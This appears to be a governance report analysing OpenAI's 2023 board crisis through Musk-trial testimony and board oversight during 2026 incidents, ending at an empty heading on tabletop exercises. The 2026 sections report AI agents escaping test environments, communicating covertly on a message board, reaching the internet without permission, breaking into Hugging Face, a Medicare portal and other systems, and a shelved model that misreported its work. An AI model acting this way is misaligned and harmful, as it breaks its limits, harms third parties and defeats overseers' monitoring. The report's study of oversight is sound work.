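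The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The unanimous verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). Bloomberg Law reported that the case was heading to appeal. The jury did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes the claim that Altman misled his board.

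Sworn testimony is better evidence than anonymous quotes in the press, because witnesses who lie risk prosecution. But many of these witnesses had something at stake. Musk owned a rival, xAI. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had both left to found their own AI companies. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board until early 2023, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports.

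### What directors say Altman kept from them

The best-supported complaint concerns the board's lack of notice before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", and she came to believe that Altman didn't want to help it oversee him. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Zilis's testimony that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice. McCauley gave a similar account. Toner and McCauley later voted to dismiss Altman and might want to justify that vote, but Zilis had left the board by then and sent him a message of support afterward.

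The evidence about OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in other companies, is thinner. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) lists Altman's ownership stake in the fund among the subjects on which he allegedly lied or left something out. McCauley testified more generally that directors worried about undisclosed conflicts of interest. Zilis had been uneasy about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested, though she objected mainly to the size of the bet on an unproven technology. A person can own a fund on paper without profiting from it, but directors can't judge whether a conflict matters until they know it exists.

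A third complaint concerns a safety review by OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group of staff who reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, to skip this review. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. On Murati's account, Altman misled an executive and not the board directly, but directors who relied on the review process would have had a false picture of it.

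Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. They asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That seems right, because a chief executive who skips a review and gets lucky may skip the next one. But the trial ended without a finding on whether those assumptions were true.

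The last episode, among the directors themselves, began in October 2023, when Toner published a paper that included some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman then falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Like Altman, Sutskever objected to the paper. He said in his deposition that he had found it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he had at one point supported removing Toner. Even so, a chief executive who misreports one director's views to another can affect who sits on the board that oversees him.

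At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. He also called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

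### The memo that two executives put together

The directors learned of several of these matters because senior executives bypassed Altman. Murati had first tried raising her concerns with him directly. In September 2022 she wrote down her complaints about his management, including "constant panic" and shifting priorities, and apparently shared the document with him. According to Field, Murati asked him to bring his concerns to her instead of letting her hear them from others. Murati testified that problems with Altman continued after his return in 2023.

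Toner testified that the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns. The independent directors then asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. It opened with the claim that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email. He explained in his deposition that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

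Secrecy protected the memo but also kept anyone from checking its claims. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon about the safety review, and at his deposition he still did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through it. He passed on a story Murati had heard from a colleague about Altman's departure from a previous job, but never asked the colleague about it. The memo suggested people for the board to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had contacted them. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

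The memo may have been accurate. Murati later repeated its central claim about the safety review under oath, and she stood by her criticisms of how Altman ran the company. But the directors had direct knowledge of only some of the conduct they were judging, such as the launch of ChatGPT, which had surprised them. For the rest, they relied heavily on two executives, one of whom was also a voting director.

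D'Angelo might have solved this by asking Kwon one question about the safety review, without revealing why. The directors may have feared that any question would alert Altman, who could have rallied support or tried to change the board. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until a majority of directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. Acting quickly protected that majority but left the directors with less evidence to show anyone who later asked for it.

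### Four days in November

On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced it the next day. OpenAI (2023) said on its website that the board had found, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", but gave no example. Brockman lost his position as chair and quit the company.

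Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI over several years, had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that a director should have contacted him first and that he could not get clear answers afterward. He called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft first worried that the board had discovered fraud, a security problem or some other serious misconduct. The board's short statement did not rule out any of these.

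The directors also failed to secure the support of Murati, whom they had chosen to replace Altman. She had supplied much of the evidence against him, but within days she was working for his return. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to legitimize the decision and did not see how much her own support would help to do so. According to Field, Toner said that Murati was waiting to see "which way the wind would blow" and did not realize that she would determine this herself. Murati thought that the directors had not followed a trustworthy or transparent process, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

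Both criticisms can be correct. Murati could have told staff that she shared the board's concerns. But text messages shown at the trial suggest that the directors explained their reasons to her in detail only after the dismissal, when she was already in touch with Altman and Nadella. A board that depends on an executive's support needs that support before the announcement, including agreement on what the executive will tell colleagues.

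That weekend, the directors looked for ways to keep the company running without Altman. Sutskever testified that they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, but the other directors were more open to it. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider. It also issued a statement that defended its decision and repeated that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its supervision, but still gave no specifics.

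More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, which had announced it was hiring both. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed, publicly calling for his return. Sutskever had expected that employees would not "feel strongly either way". On 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who remained a director.

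### What WilmerHale found

In December, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, the board published a summary of the firm's findings but kept the full report private.

According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. WilmerHale found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons. It also found that they had acted in a hurry and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate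 removal".

The new board treated this as grounds for confidence in Altman. Bret Taylor, its chair, announced that the directors had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, and Altman rejoined the board. Taylor also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop (2024). The review found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and that the directors could remove him, but these findings don't establish that he was candid or that removing him was wise.

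The review's summary supports the claim that the directors did not dismiss Altman over concerns that a particular product was dangerous or that OpenAI was moving too fast. Murati similarly described her own criticism as "completely management related". People sometimes take the review as proof that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety, but it doesn't show that, because a board that can't trust its chief executive can't rely on what he tells it about safety. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when she thought the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

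Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale dealt with the individual episodes, because the summary doesn't mention ChatGPT, the startup fund or the safety review. Zilis testified that her biggest worry was that the public had not learned what really happened, but Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who hired the firm. A company has fair reasons to protect witnesses who spoke in confidence, but OpenAI could have published a conclusion on each episode without naming them.

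### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors still had the legal power and enough votes to keep Altman out as chief executive. They gave way because they could not stop employees from leaving the company.

OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff, models and computing power. Staff could leave, and many held shares in the company, which investors valued at more than $80 billion. Those shares would lose most of their value if it collapsed. Time attributes Altman's return to pressure from these employees, Microsoft and venture capitalists. The independent directors held no shares, which was meant to let them put the mission first, but it also meant that staff could see them as risking other people's money.

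Microsoft's offer made it much easier for employees to leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee's shares are worth $2 million if most colleagues stay and nothing if most of them go. If her best alternative job is worth $500,000 to her, she does better by staying if she thinks the chance that most colleagues will stay is above 25 percent. If Microsoft offers her a package worth $1.5 million, the threshold rises to 75 percent. Every colleague who threatens to go then makes her less confident that most will stay, so a board has very little time to persuade people before each threat prompts more.

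The example leaves out loyalty to Altman, anger at the board and pressure from colleagues. It also treats a threat to leave as sincere. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and nobody knows how many of the 750 signers would have left. The directors could have waited to find out, but they would have lost the company if the threat was real.

Some board members seem to have been willing to risk destroying OpenAI. Sutskever testified that executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, and that Toner replied that it would be consistent. In principle she had a point, since a nonprofit set up to make AI benefit humanity might sometimes do better to close its business than to run it dangerously. Sutskever said he could imagine such a case but thought this was definitely not one.

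The stronger objection to closing OpenAI is that Altman, Brockman and hundreds of researchers could have continued the work at Microsoft, whose board had no comparable mission. Nadella testified that Microsoft's position in the technology would have survived OpenAI's collapse: "It all just doesn't disappear." Closing the company might therefore have left the same people building similar models with less oversight. Once staff and Microsoft understood this, the threat to let the company fail gave the board little leverage.

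The directors still gained something from their formal power. D'Angelo kept his board seat, while Altman returned without one and regained it only after the review. A board with no power to dismiss him would probably not have obtained that review. But directors considering another dismissal now know that staff and investors can reverse one they do not understand or accept.

This problem extends beyond OpenAI's old structure. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. Anthropic's directors do answer to shareholders, including its trust, as OpenAI's did not. But no board structure can stop employees from leaving or make an investor provide more money. Toner and McCauley later argued in *The Economist* that self-regulation by AI companies would be unenforceable under the pressure of profit, and that governments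 had to play an active role. A legal ban on releasing a dangerous model would at least also apply to any company the staff moved to.

### What the directors could have explained

Before the dismissal, the directors had a reason for secrecy, because Altman might have organized against them. That reason no longer applied once they announced the dismissal, but giving details could still have exposed Murati and Sutskever as sources and might have led to a lawsuit. Altman's texts to Murati that weekend mentioned possible "crazy lawsuits" against him, so both sides were probably considering the risk of litigation.

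The directors could have told staff that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without informing its board, and that Altman had misreported one director's views to another. They knew both facts first-hand, so sharing them would not have exposed an executive as a source.

This might not have worked, because ChatGPT had made the company famous by then and staff might have seen a surprise launch as a small offense. But it would have given them something more specific to weigh than the word "candid". Toner described some of the episodes in a 2024 podcast, months too late to affect the outcome.

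Deciding when to tell Microsoft was harder. If the board had warned Nadella early, the news might have reached Altman, but giving no warning left OpenAI's largest investor guessing about fraud. It would have been less risky to call Microsoft shortly before the announcement and say plainly that the board had not found financial or security misconduct. The directors also needed a chief executive who had agreed to stay, and a prepared answer for employees worried about their jobs and shares. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

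### Which channels would have caught each problem

Better reporting might have given the directors these facts earlier and in a form they could check, though no single channel would have covered all of them.

| Episode | Channel likely to catch it | Channel likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | A duty to notify the board before any new public product | An employee hotline, because staff may have assumed that the board knew |
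| Ownership of the startup fund | A yearly signed disclosure of interests that auditors check against legal records | Safety reports and outside tests of models |
| The claim that a model could skip safety review | A record of every review and exemption, sent directly to directors | Outside tests, because a model can pass them whether or not staff reviewed it |
| The false account of McCauley's views | Regular meetings of the independent directors without the chief executive | Any channel that carries reports from staff |
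| Executives' complaints about Altman | Private sessions between directors and each senior executive | Scheduled reports that the chief executive approves |

The wording of the launch rule would matter. ChatGPT ran on a model from a series OpenAI had already developed, so a duty to report only more capable models might not have covered it. A rule covering every new way for the public to use a model would have included it, though directors would also receive some notices about trivial products.

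Directors would need to know whether the safety review was done and how good it was. Toner testified that the safety board's methods had become only "somewhat less slapdash" over time, so a record that a model had passed would have shown that a review took place, but little about its quality. An internal auditor could have examined both, if OpenAI had given one access to the reviewers' work.

Private sessions between senior executives and the independent directors would probably have helped the most, because Murati and Sutskever had concerns long before the directors heard them in full. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken often with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before discussing Altman's management with them. If each executive had met the directors every quarter, the directors could have compared several accounts over months.

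### What OpenAI changed

When OpenAI announced the review's findings in March 2024, it also announced new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict of interest policy, an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and more board committees, including one on mission and strategy. It formed the Safety and Security Committee two months later.

The conflict policy addresses the kind of problem the startup fund raised, if someone checks what executives disclose. The hotline gives staff a reporting channel that Murati and Sutskever lacked, and it covers contractors, whom many such schemes leave out. But the announcement did not specify who would read the reports or when directors would see them. It also did not mention a duty to tell the board before a launch, a record of exemptions from safety review, or regular private sessions with executives. The unpublished details may include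 some of these.

A reporting channel also depends on having staff who look for problems. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company dissolved her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Members of the two teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her continue her work. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. A new hotline would have received fewer reports with fewer specialists on staff, and fewer directors would have been able to recognize the problems reported.

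## What boards knew and decided during the incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers, and each company held back a model it considered too risky for general release. These events tested the companies' board committees and reporting channels. Executives and spokespeople gave nearly all the public explanations. Directors said very little, so although outsiders can date most of the decisions, they usually can't tell what part a board played in them.

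| Event | Dates in 2026 | Who publicly decided or explained it | Known part of the board, committee or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rewrites its Responsible Scaling Policy | 24 February | Anthropic; Holden Karnofsky led the work | Board approval likely; vote and reasons unclear |
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos | April to June | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Trustees reportedly encouraged the limits |
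| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was receiving briefings by 21 July; earlier knowledge unclear |
| Anthropic discloses its models' break-ins | 30 July | Anthropic | Unclear |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Unclear |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Rated Critical on 1 September; release began on 3 September | OpenAI | Unclear |
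| OpenAI reports its agent's access to a Medicare portal | Access on 18 June; found on 11 August; reported on 10 September | OpenAI | Unclear |
| OpenAI's second training pause | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Unclear |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | Unclear |

Where the table has "unclear", directors may have acted without anyone announcing it.

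### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were communicating through a message board and reaching the internet without permission. This was weeks before OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

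Not For Private Gain also reports that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop, and that the company resumed testing on 7 July after repairs. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

Even honest leaders could not have told the board about messages they did not know about. An escalation trigger for any model that acts outside its permitted systems would have applied in late May, about six weeks before the attack, and again in late June and early July. The first notice might have achieved little, because the staff involved did not yet understand what they had seen and directors would probably have accepted their view. But three notices in six weeks about similar behavior would have given the SSC good reason to ask why the tests were resuming.

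The committee could also have found a weakness without being warned. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on these tests. The SSC's remit covers safety practices during development, and a director who asked for a list of unmonitored tests would have learned of the gap before the attack.

The SSC seems to have heard quickly once OpenAI understood what had happened. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, a day after connecting them to the attack. It said it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions on its research systems and on their impact. It also said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, and a spokesperson repeated this in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

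"Oversight" could mean that the committee chose the outside investigators, set their questions and read their drafts, or only that it received a summary. OpenAI said the company itself was working with the security firm CrowdStrike and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research. On 28 July it added that it would go over the completed review with the SSC and its internal Safety Advisory Group. This suggests that executives ran the investigation and reported to the committee. That arrangement is normal, but it is weak when the executives' own decisions are under review.

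Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had any part in the decisions that led to the attack, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures to contain the agents.

### Two pauses in training

OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack. On 18 August, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the first pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, dates that pause to July, so the public may have learned of it weeks after it began. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

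The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI made the decision to pause on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that other agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The dates may differ because the company stopped some of the work at once and the rest a few days later.

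Directors could not have helped during the September incident. The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system caught the model after about 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. A board can ensure in advance that on-duty staff may give that instruction without asking a senior executive.

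The restart is a more suitable decision for directors. Eleven days is enough time for a committee to read a report, question the people who fixed the problem and vote. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but did not say who had to be confident. Neither the Associated Press report, which quotes the company and Altman, nor EconoTimes' account of OpenAI's November paper on managing risk mentions the SSC.

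Sharma, who wrote about the same problem at Anthropic, argues that a board should decide in advance who can impose a pause, who can override it and what must change before work restarts. He also suggests that the chief financial officer calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before directors approve a launch. OpenAI's pauses were too short to show how it would handle a delay of that length. A company that can afford to stop for eleven days might still break customer contracts or run short of cash if it stopped for three months.

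The pauses also covered training. It is uncertain whether the committee can halt training, since the published terms on halting refer only to releases. When executives stop training on their own initiative, that question remains untested.

### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal and opened some non-public files. Australian authorities said it had not accessed anyone's personal data. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August while reviewing its models' activity and told the Australian government on 10 September.

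The incident went unnoticed for 54 days, and after discovering it, OpenAI chose to wait another 30 days before telling the government. A rule about reporting to the board could not have shortened the first delay, because nobody knew there was anything to report, but better monitoring might have.

OpenAI apologized on 28 September. According to Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the affected agencies a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short preliminary notice would have avoided most of the delay, and would do the same when a company reports to its own board. The thirty-day delay was also twice as long as California's SB 53 allows for reporting a critical safety incident to the state, though this incident may not have met the statute's definition.

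The SSC had been receiving briefings for about three weeks when OpenAI found the Medicare access. If the briefings covered the wider review of models' activity, directors probably heard about the access in August and either accepted the delay or failed to shorten it by much. If the briefings covered only Hugging Face, the committee's oversight was narrower than the company's wording implied. Paul Christiano, who announced on 9 September that he was joining the committee, probably had no part in the delay.

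OpenAI's November paper describes a procedure for deciding which incidents to make public. Employees can flag an incident, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders. They may prefer to delay disclosure for the same reasons as before. A board could require executives to send such disagreements to its safety committee as well. It could also require executives to tell the committee within a day of discovering that a model had entered a government's systems, and let the committee order them to notify that government.

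### One Astra released and another shelved

On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber risk, its first model to reach that level, and began releasing it two days later. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as after release.

Not For Private Gain found that the framework contained no specific safeguards for a Critical model, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI had still not added them when it rated Astra Critical, and devised them as it went along. The coalition acknowledges that OpenAI paused some of its training and testing as Astra approached the threshold. Designing safeguards around a model whose abilities staff can observe may also have advantages over designing them around a guess made more than a year earlier.

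The gap meant, though, that directors could not check the release in the usual way, by comparing it with the framework. The SSC had to either judge for itself whether the new safeguards were adequate or trust the people who designed them. Its opinion would have mattered more on Astra than on any other model that year, but it is unclear whether the SSC gave one.

On 28 September, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests in which Astra carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations at significantly higher rates than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, so the result doesn't show that releasing a filtered version was a mistake. But it gives the committee reason to ask executives whether OpenAI had seen similar results before 3 September and, if so, who had told the directors.

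On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it reported its work to users. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* and Vanguard both quote Jain, and neither mentions the SSC.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision to scrap the model but argued that no private company should be responsible for making that decision. It is the best evidence from 2026 that OpenAI's executives will give up a release themselves. They announced it the day before the company's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

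The committee may still have contributed to it. Zico Kolter testified in May that, besides making two formal requests for delay, the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed models. A question from the committee could therefore lead to a delay that the company later announces as its own. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Executives may respect the committee, or it may not yet have asked for anything expensive.

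OpenAI's November paper describes two safety reviews, one before employees may use a model outside the research environment and one before the public may use it. Both would be convenient points to require the committee's approval. The question of whether to require it will come up again soon, because EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has also rated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity.

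### Losing the people who brief directors

A safety committee of part-time directors relies heavily on a few specialists inside the company, and several such specialists at OpenAI left or changed roles during these months. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

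In October, OpenAI's firing of safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation led to a dispute. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three of them published a letter responding to allegations about why they were fired, and that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. Safety transparency lead David Robinson, who also left the company, wrote in an essay that it took a reactive approach to safety and fixed problems only after they emerged (summarized in Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, 2026).

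People who leave a company on bad terms may judge it harshly, and companies sometimes have good reasons for a dismissal that they cannot discuss. But OpenAI had said that the SSC oversaw the investigation. If executives can dismiss investigators without consulting the committee, it may lose the people best able to tell it what the final report left out. The committee should at least hear of such a dismissal beforehand and speak to the employee alone, but it is unclear whether the SSC did either.

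### Anthropic's policy rewrite, Mythos and the July disclosures

The most important decision for Anthropic's board in 2026 was probably the February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the policy's implied commitment to pause. The previous version required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the directors presumably approved this one. It is unclear whether any of them objected or what the trustees advised. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but an executive benefits from a more flexible rule, so the directors' reasons for accepting it would be more informative than his.

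The trust's appointees also lacked a majority on the board for most of the year. They gained one on 14 April, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, and lost it when Jay Kreps resigned in May. They therefore had no majority when Anthropic rewrote its policy, released a Mythos-class model to the public in June or disclosed its models' break-ins in July.

The trust may have had more effect through advice. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and judged them too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding security weaknesses. In April it gave a limited group of partners access for defensive work. It released the first such model to the public, Fable 5, on 9 June, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Amodei has written that Anthropic waited until it had stronger safeguards against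 misuse, and that it probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

The Financial Times reported that the trustees encouraged the limited rollout. If this is right, it is the clearest known case of the trust influencing a release, though the encouragement would have been easy to accept if executives already favored a limited rollout. It would be more revealing to know whether the trustees ever recommended a delay that Amodei did not want, and how he responded. Amodei does not mention the trustees in his own account of the Mythos delay.

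On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. In late August it announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It is unclear when Anthropic's directors or its safety and risk committee learned of the break-ins, or who approved the pause. The company's rule on prompt notice to the board is narrow, so executives may not have had to tell directors immediately.

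Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence that its models had misaligned goals. It later walked this back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Before executives explain an incident to a legislature, a safety committee can help prevent this kind of mistake by asking what evidence supports the explanation and whether the staff who studied the incident agree.

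### Two readings of the same events

On the more favorable reading, the directors did not need to use their powers because executives acted first. OpenAI paused training twice and gave up a planned release, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for months at considerable cost. A power to halt can also influence executives even when unused, since a chief executive who expects the committee to refuse a model has good reason to fix or drop it before asking. Kolter's testimony about informal delays fits this account. So does Christiano's statement that he was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members took the risks, though he wrote it as he was joining, when he had seen little of their work.

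The less favorable reading is that outsiders cannot tell a working committee from an idle one. An idle committee would also have received briefings in July, and executives might still have paused training under pressure from the press, regulators and their own staff. Kolter's testimony is the only specific evidence that the committee changed anything, and he gave it before the summer's incidents, without publicly explaining when or why the committee had intervened.

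The favorable reading is plausible for GPT-6.1 Astra, but not for the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, because executives did not act first. Staff saw warning signs, the company kept testing, and the committee either wasn't told or was told and did not prevent the attack. For the rest of the year, the second reading is more accurate because it is a weaker claim. The public evidence doesn't show that the SSC was idle, and silence isn't proof that it was.

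The silence is only weak evidence that the committee was idle, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. The calculation covers the six OpenAI decisions in 2026 on the Hugging Face review, the two pauses, the notice to Australia and the two Astra models. It assumes that a working committee would change the executives' plan in half of them, and that outsiders would hear of one such change in five. The chance of hearing about a change is then 10 percent for each decision, and the chance of hearing about none in all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. With an idle committee, outsiders would certainly hear of none. Someone who had thought a working committee and an idle one equally likely would therefore raise the probability of an idle one only to about 65 percent after hearing of no changes.

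If a working committee had a 50 percent chance of changing each decision, it would have only a 1.6 percent chance (0.5⁶) of changing none of six. If OpenAI disclosed every change, disclosing none would therefore be strong evidence that its committee was not working. The calculation assumes the six decisions were independent, but they were not. Executives may also anticipate the committee's objections and adjust their proposals beforehand, so for outsiders to judge the committee, a company would have to disclose what it asked as well as what it changed.

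### Disclosures that would tell them apart

For each incident, pause or major release, a company could publish a short record containing:

- when the committee first heard about it, and from whom
- what executives planned to do before the committee responded
- what the committee asked for, and whether the plan changed
- who took part in the decision, and whether anyone dissented or recused themselves

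The executives' original plan matters most, because without it a reader can't tell whether the committee influenced the decision or simply agreed with it.

Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI for much of this information, including how the company kept the SSC informed as incidents came to light and what the committee did in response. It also asks how much money and staff the company gives the committee, so that outsiders can track changes from year to year. The agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring require an annual public report on its progress toward its mission, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. That report would be a natural place to record the committee's decisions, though someone outside the company would still have to check that executives had not left out embarrassing ones.

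Legislators and regulators can also question the company. On 31 July, the chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, Ogles (2026), wrote to Altman about transparency and the security of development and testing. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Legislators and regulators could write to Kolter to ask what the committee knew and when, because a chief executive is not the best person to answer that.

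California's lawsuit may produce the most evidence. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued on 16 November, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the defendants include both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the SSC. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company has disclosed publicly.

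The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If the case reaches discovery, the minutes and briefing papers of the foundation's SSC from May to July could help test that claim by showing whether anyone told the directors about the agents before the attack.

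## Designing and running a board tabletop exercise

A board can look for weaknesses in its reporting and decisions before an incident by holding a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through and decide what they would do as an invented crisis unfolds. A facilitator leads the discussion and hands out injects, which are new pieces of information that force a decision.

Two US government agencies publish free guidance on running a tabletop exercise. FEMA, which manages emergencies, sets out a general method in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). CISA, which works on cybersecurity, turns that method into 14 steps in its *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023). Both documents are aimed mainly at public agencies and infrastructure operators, so a board has to adapt their advice.

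A board exercise differs from an operational one mainly in testing whether directors have the authority to act, get the information they need and are willing to accept the consequences of acting. An operational exercise tests the technical response, such as whether engineers can isolate a server within 20 minutes, and may use real equipment. Even if engineers contain a theft perfectly, the directors could hear of it a week late, or approve a launch that they have no power to approve.

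### Choosing the decisions to test

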